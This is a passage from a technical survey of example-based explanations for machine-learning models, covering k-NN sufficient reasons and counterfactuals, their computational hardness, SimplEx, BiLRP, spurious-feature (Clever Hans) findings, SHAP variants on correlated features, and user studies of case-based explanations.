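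Sufficient reasons also have a weakness, because they must hold for every input, including ones that never occur. In the six days of the electricity example, humidity was always temperature plus 40. If we label the four warm days high and the two cool days low, and use k = 1 again, temperature alone determines the class of any day that fits this pattern. But {temperature} is not a sufficient reason for the query (30, 70), because the class would change to low on an imaginary day at (30, 50). The only sufficient reason is the full set of features. One could restrict the definition to realistic inputs, but somebody would then have to decide which inputs are realistic.

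For images, even a minimal sufficient reason may be a set of scattered pixels that means little to a person. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) instead applies the idea to the similarities that a neural network computes between parts of an image and learned prototypes. In these networks, the prototypes are parts of training images, and the usual explanation displays only the few that match best.

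Soria and colleagues give an example in which an image matches the beak of a royal penguin with a score of 8, and the network classifies it as a royal penguin rather than an emperor penguin by 115 points to 47. A second image matches the royal beak equally well, but also matches two emperor penguin prototypes with scores of 6 and 7, and the network classifies it as an emperor penguin by 137 to 115. An explanation that displays only the best match would show the royal beak for both images. Soria and colleagues therefore look for a set of similarities large enough to guarantee the class. k-NN doesn't have this problem, since the labels of all k neighbours determine the vote. Even with such a set, the user still has to work out what in the image made a prototype match.

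### The nearest counterfactual

Barceló and colleagues measure the size of a counterfactual change with the same distance that the classifier uses to find neighbours, so the nearest counterfactual is the closest input with a different class. Like the nearest neighbour, it can change when the features are measured in different units. For yes-or-no features, they use Hamming distance, which is the number of features on which two inputs differ. The silent alarm has two nearest counterfactuals, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), both at distance 2, because someone has to switch the system on and open either the door or the window.

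A larger example is a classifier with k = 1 that distinguishes handwritten 4s from 9s in black-and-white images of 784 pixels. It correctly labels a test image as a 4 because the most similar training image is a 4. The smallest change to the test image that would make a 9 its nearest neighbour is 13 pixels.

The two neighbours alone would show a 4 and a 9 that differ in many places. The 13 pixels show which differences would have been enough to change the class, and according to Barceló and colleagues they correspond to key structural differences between the digits. But the pixels matter only as a group, since 12 changes are never enough, and no single pixel determines the prediction. A different set of 13 pixels may also work just as well.

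Counterfactuals and sufficient reasons constrain each other. Every sufficient reason for the 4 must include at least one of the 13 changed pixels. Otherwise the altered image would match the original on every pixel in the sufficient reason and still be classified as a 9, which contradicts the definition of a sufficient reason.

### What makes an explanation hard to compute

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. If the work grows as the cube of the input size, for example, doubling the input multiplies the work by eight. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and the known exact methods can become too slow to be practical as the number of features grows.

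The idea behind NP-hardness is that some answers are easy to check but apparently hard to find. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, give the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which can take a long time to solve but only seconds to check. A polynomial-time method for even one NP-hard problem would give us such a method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but the question was still open at the end of November 2026.

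The table summarises Barceló and colleagues' results for two classes and odd k. "Hard" means that no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false.

| Distance | k | Nearest counterfactual | Minimal sufficient reason | Minimum sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | any fixed value | polynomial | polynomial | hard |
| Manhattan | 1 | hard | polynomial | hard |
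| Manhattan | fixed, 3 or more | hard | hard | hard |
| Hamming | 1 | hard | polynomial | hard |
| Hamming | fixed, 3 or more | hard | hard | hard |

Finding a minimum sufficient reason is hard in every case considered. It is probably harder still for Hamming distance with k of 3 or more, because even checking whether a proposed set of features is sufficient is hard in that case.

The proof shows that a fast method would also solve vertex cover, an old problem about networks. A town wants to post as few guards as possible at its junctions so that every street has a guard on at least one end. Suppose one street joins junctions 1 and 2, and another joins junctions 2 and 3. Each junction becomes a yes-or-no feature, and each street becomes a negative record with 1s at its two ends, which gives (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The positive records are copies of these with one of the 1s changed to 0,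 which gives (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). With k = 1, the query (0, 0, 0) is positive.

A set of features is a sufficient reason for this prediction exactly when guards at those junctions would cover every street. The set {2} is the minimum sufficient reason, because one guard at the middle junction covers both streets. The set {1, 3} is also sufficient, and it is minimal because removing either guard leaves a street uncovered. The same translation works for a town of any size, so a fast method for finding minimum sufficient reasons would also give a fast way to find the smallest set of guards.

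A minimal sufficient reason is easier to find, if one can check whether a given set of features is sufficient. A program starts with all the features, leaves out each one in turn, and puts it back only if the rest are no longer sufficient. The result can depend on the order. For the silent alarm, the program ends with {1, 2} if it leaves out the system switch first, and with {3} if it leaves out the door first. Two programs could therefore give the same user different but correct reasons for the same prediction.

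For Manhattan distance and k = 1, the check is simple. For each record of the other class, we copy its values into all the query's features outside the set and see whether the query's class changes. If it never does, the set is sufficient, because no other values could bring the query closer to one of those records relative to the records of its own class. With k = 3, the check is hard because changing the class requires the query to be close to two records of the other class at the same time, and moving it towards one may move it away from the other.

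### Why Euclidean distance is easier

The results for counterfactuals depend on the shape of the boundary between two records. Under Euclidean distance, an input x is at least as close to record a as to record c if

$$\lVert x-a\rVert^2\le\lVert x-c\rVert^2\iff 2(a-c)^{\top}x\ \ge\ \lVert a\rVert^2-\lVert c\rVert^2$$

The squared length of x appears on both sides of the first inequality and cancels. The remaining terms are linear in x, so the boundary is a straight line for two features and a flat surface for more.

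For k = 1, each record of the other class has a region of inputs that are closer to it than to any record of the predicted class. Every such region has flat sides. Finding the point of a flat-sided region that is closest to the query is a standard problem, called convex quadratic programming, with a polynomial-time solution. Solving it for each region and keeping the closest point gives the nearest counterfactual. (If ties go to the predicted class, one has to move slightly past the boundary.)

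Under Manhattan distance, the boundary has bends. Suppose a query is at (0, 0), a record of its own class is at (9, 5) and a record of the other class is at (10, 7). Their distances from the query are 14 and 17, a gap of 3. Raising the query's first feature from 0 to 9 reduces both distances equally, so the gap stays at 3. Raising it from 9 to 10 reduces the gap to 1, and going beyond 10 has no further effect on the gap. Changing the first feature alone therefore can't change the class. Raising the second feature alone starts to reduce the gap only after 5, and the two distances become equal at 6.5.

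So each feature must change by a certain amount before it helps at all, and there is a limit to how much it can help. With hundreds of features, the task is to find the combination that makes up the difference between the two distances with the least total change. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one must choose items of sufficient total value without exceeding a weight limit. Barceló and colleagues use it to prove that finding the nearest counterfactual is hard even if the training set has only one record of each class. With Euclidean distance there is no such threshold, because each additional unit of a feature changes the difference between the two squared distances by the same amount.

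A polynomial-time method can still be far too slow in practice. With 500 records in each class, the Euclidean method has 500 regions to search for k = 1. For k = 5, it has one region for every choice of three records from the other class and two from the predicted class, or about 2.6 trillion regions. If k is not fixed in advance, finding the nearest Euclidean counterfactual is also NP-hard. Barceló and colleagues leave open whether Euclidean distance is the only one in its family for which fixing k makes the problem tractable, and whether a fast method could find sufficient reasons nearly as small as the minimum.

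### Running times

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and modern solvers can often handle NP-hard problems of moderate size. Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2023), in *Explainable Data-Driven Optimization*, wrote the search for k-NN counterfactuals as an integer program, a type of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each training record has a variable that is 1 if the record is among the k neighbours of the counterfactual and 0 otherwise. They report that the method was fast for small samples but did not scale well.

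In *Optimal counterfactual explanations for k-Nearest Neighbors using Mathematical Optimization and Constraint Programming*, Contardo, Fukasawa and colleagues (2023) made the search for counterfactuals faster, partly by discarding records. Once the program has found one counterfactual, it can ignore any record too far from the query to be a neighbour of a closer counterfactual. The program can also exclude impossible changes, such as a decrease in a person's age.

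The tests used samples of up to 4,000 records from nine datasets, with Manhattan distance and k between 5 and 35. The average time fell from 780 to 451 seconds (42 per cent). Runs that reached the one-hour limit were counted as taking exactly an hour, so the true times were longer. A bank could wait seven or eight minutes to explain a rejected loan application, but not if it had thousands to explain every day.

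Barceló and colleagues ran experiments on a 2020 laptop, only for k = 1, using random yes-or-no data and handwritten digits. In their introduction, they report that even for NP-hard problems, explanations took less than two minutes for hundreds of features and thousands of records. In their section on the experiments, they give a more cautious figure of up to a thousand records. For yes-or-no features, they compared a commercial optimiser with a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas. The optimiser handled larger problems, but it ran on eight threads while the other program ran on one.

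A feature score takes much less computation. Bley and colleagues' method takes about as long as classifying the query twice, because it focuses on the records that determine the vote. With k = 1 and a suitable setting, it takes the difference between the two squared distances and divides it among the features. In the example at the start of this section, temperature gets all 360 points with the first training set and none with the second. In their tests on several datasets, removing the features their method scored highest changed the predicted class sooner than removing those that general-purpose methods scored highest.

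*Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) proposes an even simpler score for k-NN. For each feature, it takes the average distance to neighbours of the other classes and subtracts the average distance to neighbours of the predicted class. With one neighbour from each class, this score also assigns all the importance to temperature in the first training set and to humidity in the second.

Neither score can replace a sufficient reason, though. For the silent alarm, the two nearest records with the alarm sounding are equally close to the query. If the software compares the query with (1, 0, 1), the door and the system switch get equal scores and the window gets zero. If it picks (0, 1, 1), the door gets zero instead. Either way, a reader cannot tell from the scores that the system being off is enough alone to keep the alarm silent.

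## Methods that add feature scores to similar cases

For a k-NN classifier, researchers can compute feature scores from the distances that decide the vote. For most other models, they have to run the model on altered inputs or compute its derivatives, and then add the resulting scores to the similar cases.

Some of these scores show which features affect the prediction, and others show which features make two cases similar. A feature can make two days similar in a network's hidden layer without affecting the forecast, as humidity did in the earlier network, whose output was T + 20.

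### Local models and weighted distances

Nugent and Cunningham first find out what drives the prediction and then use the answer to choose a case. Their system explains a neural network that predicts the level of alcohol in a person's blood. It works in four steps:

1. It makes many copies of the query and alters one feature in each, by adding noise to a number or swapping one category for another.
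2. It runs the network on every altered copy.
3. It fits a linear regression to the network's predictions, giving more weight to copies closer to the query.
4. It searches the training records with a weighted distance, in which the size of a feature's regression coefficient determines its weight.

Four altered copies of the electricity query (30, 70) are enough to find the coefficients. The model T + 20 forecasts 49 and 51 when the temperature is a degree lower or higher, and 50 both times when the humidity is a point lower or higher. Its coefficients are therefore 1 for temperature and 0 for humidity, while those for H − 20 are 0 and 1. Among the four days from the Mahalanobis example, the weighted search then picks (30, 68) for T + 20 and (28, 70) for H − 20.

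The altered copies can distinguish the two models because they include days such as (29, 70), which break the recorded pattern that humidity equals temperature plus 40. The past day adds a real outcome that the user can compare with the forecast.

The system also turns the coefficients into a short text. In one example, the network predicted a level of 26 for a 79 kg man who had drunk 9.9 units in 200 minutes. The retrieved case was a 70 kg man who had drunk 9.6 units in 270 minutes and had a level of 21. The text named amount and duration as the most important features, and said that the second man's longer duration and smaller amount both lowered his level. It left out the 9 kg weight difference as insignificant. In another example, with about half as much alcohol, the text mentioned a 5 kg difference. This seems backwards, since weight should affect the level more when someone has drunk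 more.

The system computes new coefficients for each query, so a feature can matter for one query and not for another. For a man who had drunk nothing, its coefficients showed that only the amount he drank mattered. This is correct, because weight and gender make no difference when there is no alcohol in the blood. Computing coefficients for each query partly answers Hüllermeier's objection that a single set of weights can't make humidity matter only on hot days.

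A feature can affect the prediction even if its coefficient is near zero. Blood alcohol rises after drinking and then falls. At the peak, a few minutes either way change almost nothing, so the coefficient for time is close to zero, though an hour would make a clear difference. Without feature scaling, the size of a coefficient also depends on the feature's units, so measuring time in hours instead of minutes makes its coefficient 60 times as large.

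### Cases between the query and the decision boundary

Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues argued in *Explanation oriented retrieval* (2004) that the nearest neighbour may not be the most convincing case. They prefer a case between the query and the decision boundary. Cummins and Bridge give the example of a woman in a bar who tells a friend not to drive home because the friend is over the drink-driving limit. Someone of the same weight and gender who had eaten the same amount, drunk less and still been over the limit is a stronger precedent than someone who had drunk slightly more.

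Choosing such a case requires knowing in which direction each feature works. In the original method, an expert supplies this knowledge by drawing a curve for each feature and each class. The usefulness of a past case x for explaining why the query q belongs to class c is then

$$\mathrm{Exp}(x,q,c)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,\exp_j(x_j,q_j,c)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

if x also belongs to class c, and 0 otherwise. Here exp_j is the expert's curve for feature j and has nothing to do with the exponential function. For units of alcohol and the class "over the limit", the curve is high for people who drank less than the person in the query, though it falls off gently as the gap grows, and low for people who drank more. Five features and two classes require ten curves. In a test with nine queries, an expert preferred the case chosen in this way to the nearest neighbour eight times. The exception was a nearest neighbour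 identical to the query.

Cummins and Bridge replace the curves with a search for the nearest miss, the most similar record of a different class. The boundary must lie between the query and the nearest miss. Their simplest version, Sim-Miss, cites the record of the predicted class most similar to the nearest miss. If the classes form irregular regions, this record may lie on the far side of the nearest miss. Global-Sim therefore also requires the cited record to be more similar to the query than the nearest miss is. Attr-Sim makes the same comparison feature by feature and prefers records that pass it on the most features.

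With k = 3, a stray record of the other class can lie right beside the query without changing the vote. Such a record would give a misleading idea of where the boundary is, so all three versions accept a nearest miss only if it is farther from the nearest record of the predicted class than the query is.

In the electricity data, suppose the four warm days have the label "high" and the two cool days the label "low". The nearest miss for (30, 70) is the 20-degree day, and all three versions cite the 28-degree day. The argument is that demand was high even at 28 degrees and a humidity of 68, so it should certainly be high tomorrow. That persuades only a reader who already believes that heat and humidity raise demand. Under the model 2T − H + 60, which also fits all six days, the drier air on the 28-degree day was a reason to expect higher demand. The method uses class labels and, in the original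 version, an expert's opinion, but it does not test how a feature affects the model's output, so it supports the predicted class without showing which feature drives the prediction.

Cummins and Bridge compared the methods on the data from Dublin pubs. Across 4,200 test queries, the expert's curves failed to produce a suitable case 5 per cent of the time, Sim-Miss 20 per cent, Attr-Sim 24 per cent and Global-Sim 41 per cent. They also asked 30 staff and students which of two cases better convinced them of a correct prediction. Sim-Miss beat the expert's curves by 27 votes to 2, with one person undecided. Cummins and Bridge acknowledge that the curves may have been wrong for this problem.

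A case near the boundary is also more likely to be a recording error, since mislabelled records tend to lie at the edge of their class. Even a well-chosen case may have features that point the other way. A man who was over the limit despite weighing more and drinking less is a good precedent, unless he had also eaten less. In *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning*, Doyle adds text that can point out such features. Doctors at the Kern Medical Center in California used and evaluated a system of this kind for bronchiolitis, a viral infection in young children.

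### Rebuilding the query from chosen examples

SimplEx, the method that Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, works inside a neural network. The user first chooses a set of examples, called the corpus, which need not come from the training data. A doctor might choose patients they know. If the query has the hidden representation h and corpus example c has h_c, SimplEx looks for the mixture of examples that comes closest to the query:

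$$\min_{w}\ \Big\lVert h-\sum_c w_c h_c\Big\rVert\qquad\text{with } w_c\ge 0,\ \ \sum_c w_c=1$$

The remaining distance is the residual. The method requires the network's last layer to be linear, so the same mixture also approximates the output. The mixture's weights multiply the network's outputs for the examples, whereas the case weights discussed earlier multiply recorded outcomes.

To bring in features, Crabbé and colleagues choose a baseline input x₀, such as an average patient, with the hidden representation h₀. They move in a straight line from the baseline to each corpus example and add up the changes in the hidden representation that come from feature i. If g is the function that computes the representation, the result is the integrated Jacobian:

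$$j_{c,i}=(x_{c,i}-x_{0,i})\int_0^1\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}\big(x_0+t\,(x_c-x_0)\big)\,dt$$

This is a vector. To turn it into a score, they measure how far it points from the baseline towards the query:

$$p_{c,i}=\frac{\langle h-h_0,\;j_{c,i}\rangle}{\lVert h-h_0\rVert^2}$$

If the mixture reproduces h exactly, the scores w_c p_{c,i} add up to 1 over all examples and features.

Suppose the hidden layer passes on temperature and humidity unchanged, the corpus contains the days (33, 73) and (25, 65), and the baseline is the average day, (29, 69). A mixture of the two corpus days reproduces the query (30, 70) exactly.

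| Day | Mixture weight | Temperature score | Humidity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (33, 73) | 0.625 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| (25, 65) | 0.375 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Total | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Temperature and humidity each get half the credit whether the network's output is T + 20 or H − 20, because the scores do not depend on the output. They show how the features of the examples combine to resemble the query in the hidden layer.

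The integrated Jacobians can also help to find which feature drives a forecast when they are combined with the network's last layer, which supplies the information that the similar days lacked. Crabbé and colleagues prove that passing the Jacobians through this layer gives Integrated Gradients, an established feature attribution method. For T + 20, this method gives temperature a score of 1 and humidity a score of 0, which accounts for the difference between the forecast of 50 and the baseline forecast of 49. For H − 20, it attributes the difference to humidity.

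The experiments used one network that predicted deaths from prostate cancer, with a corpus of 100 patients, and another that recognised handwritten digits, with a corpus of 1,000 images. About five examples were enough to reproduce the hidden representations and the outputs almost perfectly. Averaging the nearest neighbours in the hidden layer was less accurate, and it got worse beyond a small number of neighbours because the average then included irrelevant ones.

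Crabbé and colleagues tested the feature scores by blacking out the highest-scoring pixels in 500 corpus images and measuring how much the residual grew. With few pixels blacked out, the residual grew more than when they used Integrated Gradients to select the pixels. With many, the two methods did equally well. This confirms that the highest-scoring pixels matter for rebuilding the hidden representation, but the test did not measure their effect on predictions.

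The residual helped detect patients whom the corpus covered poorly. Crabbé and colleagues trained the cancer model on American patients and then rebuilt 100 American and 100 British patients from an American corpus. The British patients, who were generally older and at earlier stages of the disease, tended to have larger residuals. Sorting by residual separated the two groups better than the nearest-neighbour methods did, though not perfectly.

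A small residual does not guarantee a good prediction. For one British patient whom the model misclassified, the American corpus supplied very similar patients, all correctly classified, which gave a doctor no reason to doubt the prediction. With a British corpus, the most important example was a patient whom the model had also misclassified, which would have given a doctor a reason for doubt.

The mixture is not always unique. If one example lies exactly halfway between two others in the hidden layer, SimplEx can use it in place of equal parts of both. The patients in the explanation may therefore differ even when the model is the same. The feature scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline in the weather example were (30, 60), humidity would get all the credit and temperature none, because the query differs from that baseline only in humidity.

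### Splitting a similarity score over pairs of features

*Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) introduces BiLRP, a method that explains why a network treats two inputs as similar rather than why it makes a particular prediction. BiLRP applies to similarities that are dot products of hidden representations.

A dot product multiplies something from one input by something from the other, so its natural parts belong to *pairs* of features. Suppose a hidden layer has a single number, the sum of the temperature and humidity deviations from their averages. If the query has deviations of 2 and 1 and a past day has 3 and 1, their representations are 3 and 4 and the similarity is 12. It splits into four parts:

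| | Past day's temperature (3) | Past day's humidity (1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Query's temperature (2)** | 6 | 2 |
| **Query's humidity (1)** | 3 | 1 |

For a linear network with h = Wx, the general formula is

$$\langle Wx,\,Wx'\rangle=\sum_{i,i'}\langle W_i,W_{i'}\rangle\,x_i\,x'_{i'}$$

where W_i is the column of W that belongs to feature i. Deep networks are not linear, so BiLRP relies on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP takes one number in the network, divides it among the neurons of the layer below according to their contributions, and repeats this until it reaches the input. BiLRP runs LRP on both inputs for every number in the hidden representation, multiplies the two sets of results and adds up the products. In networks of a common type without bias terms, the scores for all pairs add up to the similarity.

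Such scores are hard to check because nobody knows the correct explanation for a real network. Eberle and colleagues therefore trained a network to count how many positions match in two sequences of six digits. The trained network's counts were almost exactly right, so the correct explanation was the list of matching positions. BiLRP's scores were closer to this list than those of three simpler methods.

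On photographs, the method often produced sensible matches, such as the eyes of two birds. It also showed that a network had matched a horse's muzzle to a sheep's head. In another pair of photographs, each with a large animal, the similarity came mostly from a small white calf elsewhere in the first picture. In frames from a video of a footballer taking a corner, part of the similarity came from the corner flag. A person who saw only the two most similar images would probably have attributed the similarity to the footballer.

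Eberle and colleagues also compared tables of numbers in astronomy textbooks from the 15th to 17th centuries. A general image network judged two tables similar partly because of their borders, and it did not tell their digits apart. A network the researchers had designed for the task matched the digits. They compared the networks on only one pair of tables, so the result does not show how often the general network goes wrong.

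### Similarities that rest on the wrong features

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) used BiLRP to look for networks that rate inputs as similar for bad reasons. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. The study covered networks that learn general representations without task-specific labels and that developers then use for many tasks.

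PubMedCLIP is a model that represents medical images. A classifier trained on its representations detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with a balanced accuracy of 88.6 per cent. An analysis with BiLRP found that two X-rays of COVID patients were similar largely because both had text printed on them. Because the two X-rays shared a diagnosis, either one would have seemed a good explanation for the classifier's prediction on the other.

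The test data came from two collections, and all the COVID cases came from one of them. In that collection, the classifier wrongly diagnosed COVID in 10 of the 25 patients without it (40 per cent), a sample too small to estimate the rate precisely. The errors are consistent with the classifier relying on text on the image, since that text does not separate patients with COVID from those without it within the same collection.

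The evidence for everyday photographs is stronger, because Kauffmann and colleagues changed the suspicious feature and confirmed that it affected predictions. BiLRP had indicated that CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, matched two pictures of garbage trucks through a logo in the corner. When they added the logo to every truck picture, the accuracy of a classifier based on CLIP fell from 85.0 to 80.5 per cent. After they removed the parts of the network that responded most to text, accuracy on the pictures with the logo returned to 85.0 per cent.

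On photographs of fish, the networks matched the people in the pictures and made little use of the fish. One network's accuracy on pictures with people, after rebalancing the classes, was 78.6 per cent, compared with 82.2 per cent on the original pictures. For another network, the figures were 75.6 and 83.1 per cent.

Distances between raw pixels can also depend on irrelevant features. Kauffmann and colleagues examined a detector that flags a product as defective if its picture is far from the nearest pictures of intact products. Part of this distance came from fine detail in the background. When they switched to a smoother method of shrinking the pictures, which improved picture quality, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent. Blurring the pictures beforehand solved most of the problem.

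### Hiding parts of one input

*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (Meijer and Bos, 2025) presents a method that only needs to run the network, whereas BiLRP needs access to its layers. Distance Explainer compares a picture with a fixed reference, which can be another picture or a caption. By default, it makes 1,000 copies of the picture, hides a random half of each, and computes the cosine distance between each copy's representation and the reference's. It then keeps the closest 10 per cent of copies and the farthest 10 per cent. A region that is often visible in the closest copies and often hidden in the farthest ones makes the two inputs similar.

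Meijer and Bos first tried weighting every copy by its distance, but the distances often differed by less than 0.0001, so the weights were nearly equal. Ranking the copies avoids this problem, which is another instance of the concentration of distances.

When they compared a bee with a fly, the wings increased the similarity between the pictures and the bee's stripes reduced it. The maps changed little when they added noise to the picture. They also shuffled the network's weights to check that the maps depended on the weights. Shuffling from either end of the network destroyed the pattern almost at once, but shuffling one middle layer alone left a correlation of 0.92 with the original map. The maps may therefore depend much less on some layers than on others.

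The answer can also depend on how much of the picture the method hides. For a picture of a car and the caption "a bicycle", the method highlighted the wheels when at most a tenth of the picture was visible, and the body of the car when at least a fifth was. Meijer and Bos suggest that the network may treat isolated wheels as parts of a bicycle. They also acknowledge that pictures with blacked-out areas can be very unlike the training data, so the network's response can reflect the blacked-out areas themselves. Both maps describe how the network responds to a partly hidden picture, and neither is obviously the right account of how it responds to the whole picture.

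### Which part of a training record mattered

*Training feature attribution* estimates which part of an influential training record mattered. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) applied the idea to text. One of its methods computes how the influence of a training text changes with each part of that text. Unlike ordinary feature attribution, this method can reveal a pattern that the model learned in training even if the query does not contain it.

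Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, extend this to images. They compute the cosine similarity between the gradients of a training image and the query, then measure how it changes when each pixel of the training image changes slightly. For a training image of a person with a dog, the resulting map highlighted the person when the query showed a person and the dog when the query showed a dog. A list of similar images would have included the same training image for both queries.

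They motivate the method with ridge regression, where everything is exact. Let A be the matrix (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ from the formula for case weights. The contribution of feature k of training record i to the forecast is

$$y_i\;x_{ik}\,(A x)_k$$

with x as the query. In their example, all training records but one vary only in the first feature, and the last varies only in the second. For a query that also varies only in the second feature, the formula gives all the credit to that feature of the last record, which is clearly right.

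The result is less satisfactory when features are correlated. For example, the shop forecasts cold-drink sales from the four days in the Mahalanobis example, where sales equal temperature plus 20. Its forecast for (30, 70) is 1 above the average. Summing the contributions over the four days attributes 0.53 of this to past temperatures and 0.47 to past humidities, although humidity has no effect on the forecast. The earlier split of the same case weights gave 1 and 0 because it used the query's deviations from the average instead of the past days'.

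Training feature attribution shows where in the past data the forecast came from, which may help someone looking for a bad training image. It does not identify the feature that drives the forecast. Humid days had high sales because they were also warm, and the formula counts this as a contribution from humidity.

### SHAP on two models that agree on every recorded day

The grid operator could also compute SHAP scores and read them beside the list of similar days, as the BlackRock study did beside its case weights. SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. It starts from the average forecast, reveals the features one at a time, and credits each with the change in the expected forecast. Because the change can depend on the order, it averages over all orders. With M features, the score of feature i is

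$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{M!}\sum_{R}\big[v(S_R\cup\{i\})-v(S_R)\big]$$

where R runs over the orders, S_R is the set of features revealed before i, and v(S) is the expected forecast when only the features in S are known.

Interventional SHAP, the most common version, computes v by keeping the known features at the query's values and filling in the others from past records, whether or not the combination makes sense. When only temperature is known, it runs the model on T = 30 with each of the six recorded humidities. When only humidity is known, it runs the model on H = 70 with each of the six recorded temperatures. None of these twelve combinations fits the recorded pattern.

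Conditional SHAP fills in only values that are plausible given the known values. If T is 30, humidity must be 70, so the model's input is always the query itself.

| Version | Model | v, temperature known | v, humidity known | Temperature score | Humidity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | T + 20 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| Interventional | H − 20 | 45 | 50 | 0 | 5 |
| Conditional | T + 20 | 50 | 50 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
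| Conditional | H − 20 | 50 | 50 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Both versions start from the average forecast of 45 and end at 50. Interventional SHAP separates the two models and conditional SHAP does not. For linear models, Chen and colleagues give the interventional score as

$$\phi_i=\beta_i\,(x_i-\mu_i)$$

where β_i is the coefficient and μ_i the feature's average. A feature that the model ignores has a coefficient of 0 and therefore a score of 0. The reverse does not hold. On a day at exactly 25 degrees, the average temperature, T + 20 also gives temperature a score of 0, even though temperature still drives the forecast.

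### Why correlated features make the choice contestable

We can tell the two models apart by the twelve extra days, but using such days is also the main objection to interventional SHAP. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) points out that when features are correlated, the calculation makes the model extrapolate into regions with little or no training data. A flexible model's predictions there may be accidents of its training.

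Suppose a model forecasts T + 20 when humidity is within 5 points of temperature plus 40, and 0 otherwise. On normal days, it always forecasts T + 20. But four of the twelve extra days have humidities at least 10 points away from the pattern, and the model's forecast of 0 for those days changes the interventional scores to 2.5 each. These scores correctly reflect that humidity can change this model's forecast, but an operator who wants to understand tomorrow's forecast may not care about 30-degree days with a humidity of 50 if they never happen.

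Conditional SHAP avoids such days but credits features that the model does not use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditional SHAP also gave importance to body mass index, which was not an input, because it correlates with the inputs. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) calls such scores misleading and gives the example of a model whose output is just the value of its first feature.

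There is a case for crediting features a model does not use. A lender's model, for example, might not use ethnicity but rely on a postcode that reveals it. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a long-running debate over whether such indirect influence should count. According to the paper, the conditional version of Shapley values also needs a second model of how the features are related. An error in that second model could change the explanation of the lender's model.

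Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all uses because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland instead prefer the conditional version for managing risk, because the interventional one can give implausibly large scores to highly correlated features.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and they support this with two experiments. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, then set each applicant's features to their averages one at a time, in order of their SHAP scores. The predicted risk fell much faster when they used the interventional scores. This result was almost guaranteed, because setting one feature to its average in a logistic regression changes the log odds by exactly that feature's interventional score.

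The second experiment used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The conditional scores found more of the 40 genes. The model tended to use only one gene from a correlated group, and the conditional scores divided the credit among the whole group. This helps a biologist decide which genes to test, but the scores describe the patients' genes more than the model.

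Recent work has not settled which version to use. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts found a version that treats all missing features as independent the clearest, although it produces impossible combinations of feature values even more often. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that existing software for the conditional version gives no confidence intervals with established guarantees, and supplies a method for computing them. This method addresses sampling error, not the choice between versions.

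Among the alternatives, *RelShap* (2026) describes a compromise that intervenes on features but discards inputs that a separate classifier labels unrealistic. The explanation may then depend on the quality of that classifier. In the electricity example, a strict classifier would discard all twelve extra days, which provide the only evidence that separates T + 20 from H − 20.

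## What people conclude from similar cases

A person who reads a list of similar cases may become more convinced of the prediction, better informed about the model, or better able to decide what to do, but any of these can happen without the others. For example, a similar case can make a wrong prediction convincing, and someone who understands a model well may trust it less.

Researchers have rarely tested explanations by example on people. Dodge cites a survey by Keane and Kenny, who looked at 1,102 papers on such explanations and found fewer than five with adequate user tests.

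### Conviction

The best-known result in favour of similar cases comes from Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation*. Participants read predictions of whether people leaving a pub were over the drink-driving limit. Each prediction came with a similar case, a rule or no explanation, and participants rated how convincing it was. Similar cases scored significantly better than rules. Nugent and Cunningham later cited this result to support the claim that cases convince people more than rules "in some domains".

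Nearly everyone knows that drinking more raises blood alcohol. A reader who learns that a similar man drank slightly less and was still over the limit can therefore use that knowledge to tell which feature matters and in which direction. This would be harder with 18 features of a corporate bond.

Bridge and Cummins asked 30 staff and students to choose between pairs of cases, and also measured only how convincing participants found the cases. They showed participants only correct predictions, so the study could not test whether a well-chosen case also makes a wrong prediction convincing. Sixteen of the 30 had already heard about the idea behind the method, but their choices were similar to the others'.

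*Cases are King* (Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, 2023) compared four ways of presenting a case, again with blood alcohol data. The analysis covered answers from 89 people, about 90 per cent of whom had a background in science or technology. Each participant saw 12 predictions. The explanation was the most similar case alone, that case with a table comparing it with the query, that case with a short text comparing it with the query, or that case and the nearest case with the opposite outcome. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether the explanation gave good information about the system's decision-making, whether it was convincing, and whether they would trust the system in future.

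All four versions did reasonably well, and neither the table nor the text improved significantly on the case alone. Compared with the table, adding the opposite case lowered the rating for good information by about 0.4 points and also lowered conviction and trust.

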